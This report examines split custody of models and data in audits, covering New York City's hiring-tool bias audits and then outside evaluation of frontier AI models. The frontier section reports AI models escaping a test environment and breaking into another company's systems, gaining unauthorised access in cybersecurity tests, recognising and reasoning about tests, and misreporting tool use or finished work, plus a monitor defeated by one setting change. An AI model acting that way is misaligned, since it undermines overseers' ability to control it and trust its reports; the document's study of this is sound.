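When r is below 1 and is the same for both groups, both rates rise, but the lower one rises proportionally more, so the impact ratio moves towards 1. At employer B, where the true rates were 20% and 12%, having records for only one in eight rejected applicants would give rates of 20 out of 30 for group X and 12 out of 23 for group Y. The ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.78. With no records for rejected applicants, both rates would be 100% and the ratio would be 1, so the audit would show no disparity.

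If r differs between the groups, the error can favour either group. In the earlier example, rejected Y applicants were less likely to have records, which made Y look like the favoured group. If the employer instead had records for every rejected Y applicant but for only half of the rejected X applicants, the ratio would fall to 0.36 and the tool would look worse than it is.

The published summary must state how many people had an unknown race or sex, but not how many of them the tool passed. In the city's larger example, the tool assessed 250 such people, and the impact ratio for women is 0.98. If all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, the true ratio would be about 0.81. That is an extreme case, but a reader can't rule it out from the summary. Publishing the number of unknowns who passed would narrow the range of possible ratios and take almost no extra work.

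### Guessing race and sex

Some auditors fill gaps in demographic data by guessing. The department's guidance forbids using inferred demographic data in a bias audit, but Groves and colleagues' interviewees reported that the practice continued, often by guessing applicants' race, ethnicity and gender from their names. In one case, a client with no gender data assumed that its applicants were half men and half women because the US population is. That overall split doesn't show how many of the applicants who passed were men or women. If the client assumed the same split among those who passed, the impact ratio would be 1 whatever the tool had done.

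Guesses from names contain some information, but wrong guesses mix the groups together, which tends to hide disparities. Suppose an auditor guesses wrongly for a quarter of each group at employer B, and the errors are unrelated to who passed. The auditor's "group X" would contain 75 real X applicants, of whom 15 passed, and 25 Y applicants, of whom 3 passed, for a rate of 18%. The rate for "group Y" would be 14%, so the ratio would be 0.78 instead of 0.60.

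The prohibition can still leave an auditor without enough usable records. The auditor can then turn to other employers' data or test data, but neither shows what happened to this employer's applicants. A rough estimate from real applicants, with a published error rate, might be more informative than a precise one from invented applicants. But the interviewees described guesswork that the rules forbid, and employers have little incentive to publish its error rates.

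Local Law 144 defines a bias audit by the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers must report to the EEOC on a form called the EEO-1. In December 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to end this reporting (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*). The reports cover employees, so ending them doesn't in itself stop employers from recording applicants' race and sex. But the city law still refers to categories "required to be reported" under a requirement that the EEOC has voted to abolish, and the city may need to write the categories into its own law to remove the doubt.

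## What the published hiring audits could and could not show

Employers post their audit summaries on their own websites and the city keeps no public register, so anyone comparing the results has to find them first. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits when each combination of tool and job is counted separately.

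The team could find reports for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the old results. Of the 25 reports from 2023, 13 had a successor in 2024, and some successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier reports.

### Whose applicants were in the data

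Historical data was the basis of 75% of the reports and test data of 16%. For the other 9%, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell.

Historical data can come from other employers, so the 75% is less reassuring than it looks. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report. As in the earlier pooling example, a good pooled ratio can hide a bad one at one employer.

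Some results also appeared under several employers' names. Gerchick and colleagues call these *silent duplicates* when the tool, the group and the number of applicants all match. The impact ratio and the dates of the data usually match too. They think it likely that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue drew on some of the same analyses. The same auditor, DCI Consulting Group, carried out every audit in which they found duplicates. They couldn't establish whether the cause was pooling, a shared audit or coincidence.

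In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) also found duplicates in an earlier, smaller collection, where 18 employers had published only 13 different reports. They argue that the rules require each employer to publish a unique report. That seems too strict, since two employers that contribute to the same data pool can apparently both rely on an audit of it, so duplicates don't prove a violation. But a job seeker who finds clean audits at four companies may have only one audit's worth of evidence.

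Test data had worse problems. In some audits, the scores came from a random number generator. If random scores are generated without regard to race or sex, every group's scoring rate will be close to 50% in a large sample and every impact ratio close to 1, whatever the real tool does. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. One vendor's dashboard used only test data and showed every result in green, meaning "clear".

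### What the impact ratios showed

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone. When Gerchick and colleagues counted each audit's results by sex, by race and by the two combined as separate sets, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of these low-ratio sets, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest had no clear pattern.

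An audit with many ratios has many chances to produce a low one, so the 53% doesn't mean that half of the tools were biased. An illustrative audit in *The Rules of the City of New York* would count towards the 53% because one of its 23 ratios is below 0.8. The tool in that example selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

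The same point explains the apparent conflict between Gerchick and colleagues and Wright and colleagues, who found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386. Wright and colleagues counted ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with at least one ratio below 0.8. With nine low ratios across 13 reports, most of the reports could contain one.

Some auditors also departed from the formula, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. An impact ratio calculated this way can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1. Most of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools, where DCI's way of combining results sometimes meant dividing by the rate of a group that didn't have the highest one. Dividing by a lower rate raises every ratio. If three groups pass at 50%, 45% and 38%, the lowest group's ratio is 0.76 when divided by the highest rate and 0.84 when divided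 by the middle rate.

Other gaps made the numbers hard to interpret. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose, and in 62% they couldn't find the type of job. In the earlier collection, employers left out 20% of the impact ratios because the groups were below the 2% threshold. Most of those groups were Indigenous.

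### How far missing records could move a ratio

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some of the applicants the tool assessed. The published ratios leave out these applicants, who far outnumbered those with complete records in several audits.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how different the ratios could be if those people were put back. Suppose that a tool assessed *a* applicants known to belong to a group and selected *s* of them, and that another *x* applicants have no recorded group. If *k* of the *x* belong to the group, and the tool selected *j* of those *k*, the group's true selection rate is:

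true rate = (s + j) ÷ (a + k)

The rate is lowest if all *x* belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool selected them all. So:

s ÷ (a + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

In the city's illustrative audit, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, who had the highest rate. Of the 250 people mentioned earlier, whose sex or race was unknown, some may have lacked only a record of their sex, so up to 250 could be missing from the comparison by race. With the white rate held at 412/797, or 51.7%, the possibilities include:

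| Assumption about the 250 people | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published table | 170/390 = 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All Black, all rejected | 170/640 = 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All Black, all selected | 420/640 = 65.6% | 1.27 |
| 38 Black, all 38 rejected | 170/428 = 39.7% | 0.77 |
| 38 Black, all 38 selected | 208/428 = 48.6% | 0.94 |

The ratio reported as 0.84 could therefore be anywhere from about 0.51 to 1.27. At the top of that range, Black applicants would be selected at a higher rate than white applicants, whose ratio would be 0.79. The last two rows assume that the missing people have the same racial mix as everyone else, which would make about 15% of them Black. Even then, the ratio could be on either side of 0.8. Only 22 rejected Black applicants among the 250 would be enough to bring it below 0.8.

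The range isn't a strict limit, because the calculation holds the other groups' rates fixed for simplicity. If 100 of the missing people were Native Americans whom the tool selected, and the other 150 were Black applicants whom it rejected, Native Americans would become the comparator and the Black ratio would be 0.38. That is far-fetched, and the range is more likely to be too wide, because some of the missing people would be white and the tool may have rejected most of them too. Missing records distort the ratio most when the missing people's results differ between groups. With the known racial mix, about 77 of the missing people would be white. If the tool had selected 14 of them and 7 of the 38 missing Black applicants, or 18% of each group, the ratio would be 0.85, almost the same as the published figure.

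In the audits that disclosed how many people had no demographic records, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8 if all those people belonged to the group being measured. The share fell to 28% if they were spread across groups in the same proportions as the people with records. The second assumption is more realistic, since hundreds of people without records are very unlikely to all belong to one group. But Gerchick and colleagues doubt it too, after reviewing research on how employers collect demographic data. As noted earlier, records are more often missing for rejected applicants, so the people without them may not resemble the rest.

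Both percentages are also calculated as if the tool rejected every missing member of the group. They measure the share of ratios that an auditor can't confirm as meeting the four-fifths threshold, which is much larger than the share of tools that fall short of it.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish such ranges, along with the tool's results for people whose group is unknown. In the city's example, knowing that the tool had selected 100 of the 250 would narrow the range from 0.51–1.27 to 0.61–1.07. The range would still be wide, and narrowing it much further would require the missing records.

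Readers of the audits learned about few of these doubts. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", including some for which most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor said a tool had failed.

### Why so few employers published anything

Unpublished audits may be a bigger problem than the faults in published ones. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with audit reports and 13 with the required notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

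The other 373 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover how it uses one, or might have posted its audit where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. They could therefore count the employers that had complied but not those that had broken the law.

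This is because coverage depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. A narrow definition would matter less if outsiders could check whether a tool met it, but the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's judgement. When the researchers and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, emailed the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had refrained from using them for jobs in New York. The 26 may not be typical, and the whole sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, but their replies are the most direct evidence available of why audits are missing.

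Several auditors told researchers that employers had hired them to audit a covered tool and then declined to post the audit. Another employer had posted a report with low ratios in two categories but removed it before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues couldn't establish why.

An employer with a bad result has a financial reason to hide it. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. A discrimination lawsuit that uses the published audit can cost much more. In the companion interviews, auditors said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall short of four-fifths. If they are right, employers are publishing mainly the good results, and the published ratios are a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

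### What the city checked

The New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

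These are potential violations, and there may be more than one per company. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Its authors, Timko and Schmidt, write for DCI, the firm whose audits contained the silent duplicates, so they have an interest in the subject, but their account is critical of the city and consistent with DLA Piper's.

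The department had taken its list of 32 companies from work by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, where two *Auditing the Audits* authors work. The list covered companies already known to have published an audit, so an employer that had published nothing would not have been on it.

Otherwise the department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools during the period, as Hoodline (2026) reported. Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

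Wright and colleagues had attributed the department's reliance on complaints to the law, which they read as giving it no power to start investigations. The Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint but rarely did. The Comptroller's view seems more plausible, because the department had already reviewed 32 companies it found in other people's research.

In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, stronger reviews of bias audits, checks that employers repeat them each year, and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or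 to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified, although it might look at some. Its claim about widespread non-compliance is hard to assess, since two complaints and a review of companies that had published audits would provide little evidence about other companies.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division under Commissioner Sam Levine, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws. A bill introduced in the City Council in May would create an office with its own online complaint portal. These are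 signs of intent, but penalties for missing or defective hiring audits would be stronger evidence that employers have reason to worry.

### How much of the failure split custody explains

One way to separate the causes is to imagine that every vendor and employer had given a single auditor everything it held, while the law and its enforcement stayed the same.

| Fault | Would joint access have cured it? | What else would help |
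|---|---|---|
| The employer has race and sex records, but nobody matched them to the scores | Yes | |
| Nobody recorded applicants' race or sex | No | Asking applicants before the tool screens them |
| The auditor used test data because the vendor withheld real results | Yes | |
| The auditor used test data because the tool was new | No | Repeating the audit after some months of use |
| The ratio uses the median score instead of the employer's cut-off | Only if the auditor did more than the rules require | A different formula in the rules |
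| Readers can't tell how much data came from the employer | No | A duty to publish each employer's share |
| Old audits disappear, and dates and job types are missing | No | A public register with a standard format |
| The employer decides that the law doesn't apply | No | A wider definition and outside checks |
| The employer hides a bad result | No | Enforcement |

Dividing the model and the data between parties mostly affects the quality of the audits that exist. It can explain some of the missing demographic data and some of the use of test data, but the published reports don't show how much. A summary with 250 people of unknown race looks the same whether the employer never asked them or the vendor never received the answers. Joint access to the model and the data would not stop a client from choosing which records to hand over. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI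 hiring systems*, written by two people at an auditing company, suggests that regulators discourage this by fully re-examining a small random sample of audited systems.

Split custody of the model and the data explains much less about why other audits are missing. Employers that decided the law didn't apply to them had no need to ask their vendors for data, and those that kept a finished audit private had already obtained enough data to complete it. On this evidence, employers' discretion and weak enforcement did more to keep the law from working than split custody did.

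Counting published audits may underestimate the problem of split custody, because an audit that failed for lack of data leaves no report to count. The auditor who called vendors one of the biggest obstacles to compliance was presumably thinking of such cases. An employer whose vendor refuses to cooperate may also find it convenient to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, and would then appear in a survey as an employer to which the law doesn't apply.

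The causes also reinforce each other. An employer that expects no penalty has little reason to argue with its vendor over data, or to choose a different vendor next time. If the city regularly fined employers for missing audits, more of them would insist on access to data before buying a tool. But fines could also produce more audits with random scores unless the city checked the data.

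## What outside evaluators of frontier models can and cannot see

Outside evaluators of frontier models usually receive a model to test but no records of how people use it. At the end of 2025, most had only the black-box access of an ordinary user, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 most evaluators still tested models through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Some also got versions without the usual safeguards, or models the developer had kept for internal use.

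In March 2026, an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity and become much less likely to monitor them. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an evaluator with only API access would probably have missed it.

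The second evaluation came after OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

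The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators with access similar to an employee's. But both of the 2026 evaluations examined how a developer uses models internally, in which case the developer holds the model, the logs and the results. When customers use a model, the records can be in several places.

### Who holds the records

| Arrangement | Who controls the model | Who holds prompts and answers | Is custody split? |
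|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chat product | Developer | Developer | No, except for outcomes |
| Business customer whose data the developer doesn't keep | Developer | Customer | Yes |
| Model hosted by a cloud company | Developer, though the cloud company runs it | Customer, and sometimes the cloud company | Yes |
| Open-weight model run by someone else | Anyone can download it | Whoever runs it | Yes, but the auditor can get the model |

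In the first arrangement, one company holds both the model and the data and shares neither. Anthropic keeps the inputs and outputs from its consumer apps, and OpenAI has used more than a million ChatGPT conversations in its own evaluations. These logs leave out most outcomes. For example, a conversation may include bad medical advice but no sign of whether the user followed it.

Business customers have more control over what OpenAI keeps. OpenAI stores logs of API use for up to 30 days by default, but customers can apply for *zero data retention*, under which the company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Even if OpenAI cooperates with an outside evaluator, it can't provide those records because it doesn't have them.

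Developers have found that misuse is harder to detect when they don't retain customers' conversations. An attacker might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, and neither request looks alarming alone. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by requiring at least 30 days' retention for its most capable models, starting in June 2026, although it expected customers to dislike the rule. OpenAI kept zero retention and began testing automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's conversations. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives only the category and severity of a suspected problem, while the conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys that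 the customer controls.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that can store logs in the customer's own cloud account while Anthropic's software searches them for misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. One customer said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Anthropic's *Covered Models* lets eligible customers use zero retention until the system is ready. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this kind of split custody, and it will become more common.

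Cloud hosting adds a third party. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would receive customers' data from its new model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, although developers had never seen such data from earlier models there. That arrangement didn't last, and AWS's *Data retention* now says that Amazon keeps the prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not share them with the developer. For many other models, Amazon keeps nothing. Google and Microsoft set their own terms for their clouds.

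Suppose an employer uses an Anthropic model through Amazon Bedrock to score résumés, and Amazon keeps the résumés and scores for up to a month. Anthropic controls the model, and the employer has the applicants' race and sex. A yearly bias audit would depend on whether the employer had saved its own copy of the scores, since Amazon would have deleted at least eleven months of them.

An auditor can download an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the weights, and inspect all of it. But anyone who runs a copy on their own machines keeps the logs, and the developer may not know that the copy exists. The auditor would have to find each operator and check whether they had retrained the model or removed its safeguards.

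### What a test of the model can miss

*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term *abstraction error* for a wrong conclusion that an auditor reaches by treating one part of a company or system as if it represented the whole. It describes four kinds:

- **Portfolio blindness:** the auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier version elsewhere, such as an internal research model or one adapted for a particular customer.
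- **Configuration drift:** the auditor tests one set-up, but the product uses another or later changes.
- **Non-compositional safety:** each part is safe alone, but the assembled system isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm when it can use tools and work through a long series of steps.
- **Boundary mismatch:** the public product is secure, but an attacker can steal the weights from a poorly protected internal system and run them without safeguards.

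Configuration drift is the closest parallel to the problem of cut-off scores in hiring, because outcomes can change while the model stays the same. A model's behavior can depend on its system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, and the rules that route some requests to a different model. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and a filter catches 95% of those answers. Users then receive harmful answers to 0.1% of harmful requests. If the developer relaxes the filter so that it catches only 80%, the figure rises to 0.4%, even though the weights haven't changed.

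The developer chooses the settings for its own chat product, such as the system prompt and tools, and could tell an evaluator about them. But business customers often write their own system prompts and connect their own tools, so the developer may not know the full configuration. An evaluator who tests the model before release can't know it, because many of those customers haven't built their products yet.

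Evaluators need few usage records to test for dangerous capabilities. But they need real conversations, or a good imitation of them, to find out how often a model misleads its users or whether a filter works on the requests people actually send.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer can support:

| Level | Typical access | Duration | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
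|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; staff interviews | At least months | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several years | Possibly early 2027 |
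| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates assume large investments. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, and only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out serious, deliberate deception. An AAL-1 audit is estimated to cost roughly $300,000–$600,000, rising to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The 2026 evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI were deeper than AAL-1 in some respects, but they lasted three weeks and six days respectively, too short for AAL-2.

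A higher assurance level doesn't solve split custody, because the levels describe access to the developer. An AAL-3 auditor could demand ChatGPT's logs from OpenAI, but not the conversations of a bank with zero data retention. *Frontier AI Auditing* leaves out companies that only deploy other companies' models, on the grounds that making a model safer upstream benefits many products at once. It recognises that high-risk uses also need their own assessments. An auditor would need the deployer's cooperation for those.

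### What developers learn from real conversations

Developers can use their logs to build evaluations that outsiders can't. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. A new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The share of bad replies was used to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

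OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts, made before a model's release, of how often it would misbehave. The data covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. On the types of misbehaviour for which OpenAI also had a standard test built from difficult prompts, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard test.

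Some forecasts were much worse. OpenAI had found that one of its models sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they think they can reduce. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also did no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed. When rates did change, the forecasts beat that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

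The method is unlikely to find very rare failures. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Evaluators still need to write difficult tests for rare disasters.

Williams and colleagues left out API and ChatGPT Enterprise conversations. For a separate test on coding agents, they used about 120,000 records of work by OpenAI employees. In both cases OpenAI held the model and the logs, so the method has yet to be tested on how well it predicts model behaviour in businesses that keep their own records.

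Anthropic's tool Clio summarises conversations with a language model, groups similar ones, and describes each group, so that analysts can study patterns of use without reading individual chats. These summaries can reveal uses that nobody thought to test for. But an outsider who reads a published summary can't regroup the conversations to answer a different question, or check whether the language model described them correctly.

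The same limit applies to OpenAI's forecasts. Williams and colleagues published rates and statistical comparisons but not the conversations. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real results, which makes it harder to adjust the forecasts to fit them. But OpenAI still chose the sample, ran the grader and measured the outcome.

### Models that recognise tests

Real conversations have become more valuable to evaluators because models can often tell when someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well only during tests will look safer than it is. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

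Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations and 5.1% of those from simulated ones. Many traditional tests were recognisable from their format, such as an exam-style question.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. More worryingly, in 62% to 76% of alignment tests the model reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

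Another developer makes a similar comparison. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes measuring how often the model's responses mention being in a test, both in safety evaluations and in real use. A much higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they are unrealistic. A low rate is weaker evidence that they are realistic, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Outside evaluators can count how often a model remarks that it is being tested, but they have no real conversations to compare that count with, so they have trouble telling whether the model behaved well because it is safe or because the test was obvious. They also have reasons to keep their tests secret from developers, so they may be unwilling to ask the developer to run the comparison.

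### How far public conversations can help

Outsiders can use conversations that people have agreed to make public, such as WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 of these conversations and compared the forecasts with OpenAI's private data. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the simulation used recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, only somewhat better than guessing.

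*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five OpenAI models in this way and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. Forecasts this accurate can separate common failures from very rare ones, but they can't check a developer's claim that it has halved a failure rate.

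The forecasts were much worse for failures connected with longer tasks and tool use, such as a model falsely reporting that it had finished some work. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so it is least useful for forecasting failures in the work that AI agents increasingly do.

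Outsiders may also do worse than OpenAI did with the same public data. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with the safety systems that OpenAI uses in its products, which an evaluator testing through an API might not have. Only OpenAI could check the forecasts against real use. Outsiders can't tell whether WildChat predicts other developers' failure rates equally well, so it would help if those developers ran the same comparison and published the forecast errors.

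### Why developers withhold logs

The main reason developers give for not sharing real conversations with outside researchers is privacy, which Sheahan and Carroll explain usually prevents them from doing so. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. Privacy is therefore a strong argument against handing over a copy of the conversations, but a weaker one against giving an auditor any access. OpenAI's own researchers studied conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used to improve models, and a company could ask users to allow independent audits too. An auditor might also need only counts, or could work under the developer's supervision.

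An evaluator working inside a company could also learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluator may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the audit. The risk depends on what the evaluator can take away. Banks and nuclear plants already admit inspectors under strict rules.

Liability is harder to deal with, for the same reason as in hiring. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They think developers will largely have to accept this risk, because an audit that could never reveal anything embarrassing would provide little assurance. That is reasonable, but a competitor that keeps its logs closed avoids the risk, so voluntary access may stay narrow.

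Sharing can also benefit the developer. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

### Where the comparison with hiring fails

In the hiring example, neither the vendor nor the employer could calculate a selection rate alone. A business that uses a frontier model is often less dependent on the developer. If it keeps its logs, it has the prompts, the answers and some knowledge of what happened next, which is enough to measure many failures. An outside auditor could do the same with the business's permission.

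A single business runs too few tasks to detect rare failures reliably. Suppose a model deletes a customer's files without permission in one of every 100,000 tasks, and 50 businesses each give it 20,000 tasks a year. Each business has only an 18% chance of seeing the failure in a given year. Together they would expect about ten cases, but nobody can see them all if each business keeps its logs to itself.

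Pooling the records would reveal the failure but could hide its cause, as it did with the two employers' impact ratios. If all ten cases came from one business that had told the model in its system prompt to free up storage space, the rate would be one in 2,000 at that business and zero everywhere else. An auditor with only the pooled figure of one in 100,000 would blame the model and miss the instruction that caused the deletions.

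## Getting the holders to cooperate: laws, lawsuits and contracts

The 50 businesses in that example have no general duty to pool their logs, and the developer can't force them to. A reluctant holder usually shares only when a law, court order or contract requires it. Local Law 144 puts all its duties on employers, not vendors. Newer laws tend to put duties on both, but few give an independent auditor a right to either side's records.

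### Hiring laws that divide the duties

| Law | Duties of the maker | Duties of the user | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for recruitment tools | Document the system, check its data for bias, build in automatic logs | Supervise and monitor the tool; keep the logs it controls for at least six months | From 2 December 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Give users the documents they need to assess the tool's impact | Assess the impact every year; report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it | Originally February 2026, then postponed to June 2026 |
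| California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions | May count as the employer's agent if it screens applicants on the employer's behalf | Keep the data that the system used or produced for four years | Since 1 October 2025 |

The EU's rules for recruitment tools were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Once they apply, a national regulator will be able to demand logs from the *provider* (the EU's term for the maker) if the provider controls them, and deployers will have to cooperate too. A regulator could therefore assemble both halves of an audit, but a private auditor gets no such power. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for a yearly audit, because an employer that deleted its logs after six months would have only half a year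 of results.

European data protection law also restricts the use of sensitive data, which includes ethnicity and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must control access to the data, delete it afterwards and not let other parties see it. These conditions protect applicants but are poorly suited to split custody, because the permission goes to the vendor, while the employer is more likely to hold any ethnicity records, and an outside auditor is one of the "other parties". The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus extended the permission to deployers, so anyone planning an audit should work from the amended text.

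Colorado's original act comes closest to requiring developers to help users. But it lets developers withhold trade secrets, and Sharma and Molamohammadi object that it does not define what information an impact assessment needs. Legislators debated replacing the act while delaying it, so its current text needs checking.

Other states rely more on liability and notices. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law that since January 2026 has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even unintentionally. Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, will require employers to tell applicants the tool's trade name and where its data comes from, though it requires no bias audit. An applicant who suspects discrimination will at least know which vendor is involved. Connecticut courts may also consider evidence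 of anti-bias testing, which gives companies a reason to test.

### Laws on frontier developers

State laws on frontier models mostly require developers to publish and report information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law gives an independent auditor a right to query a model or read usage records.

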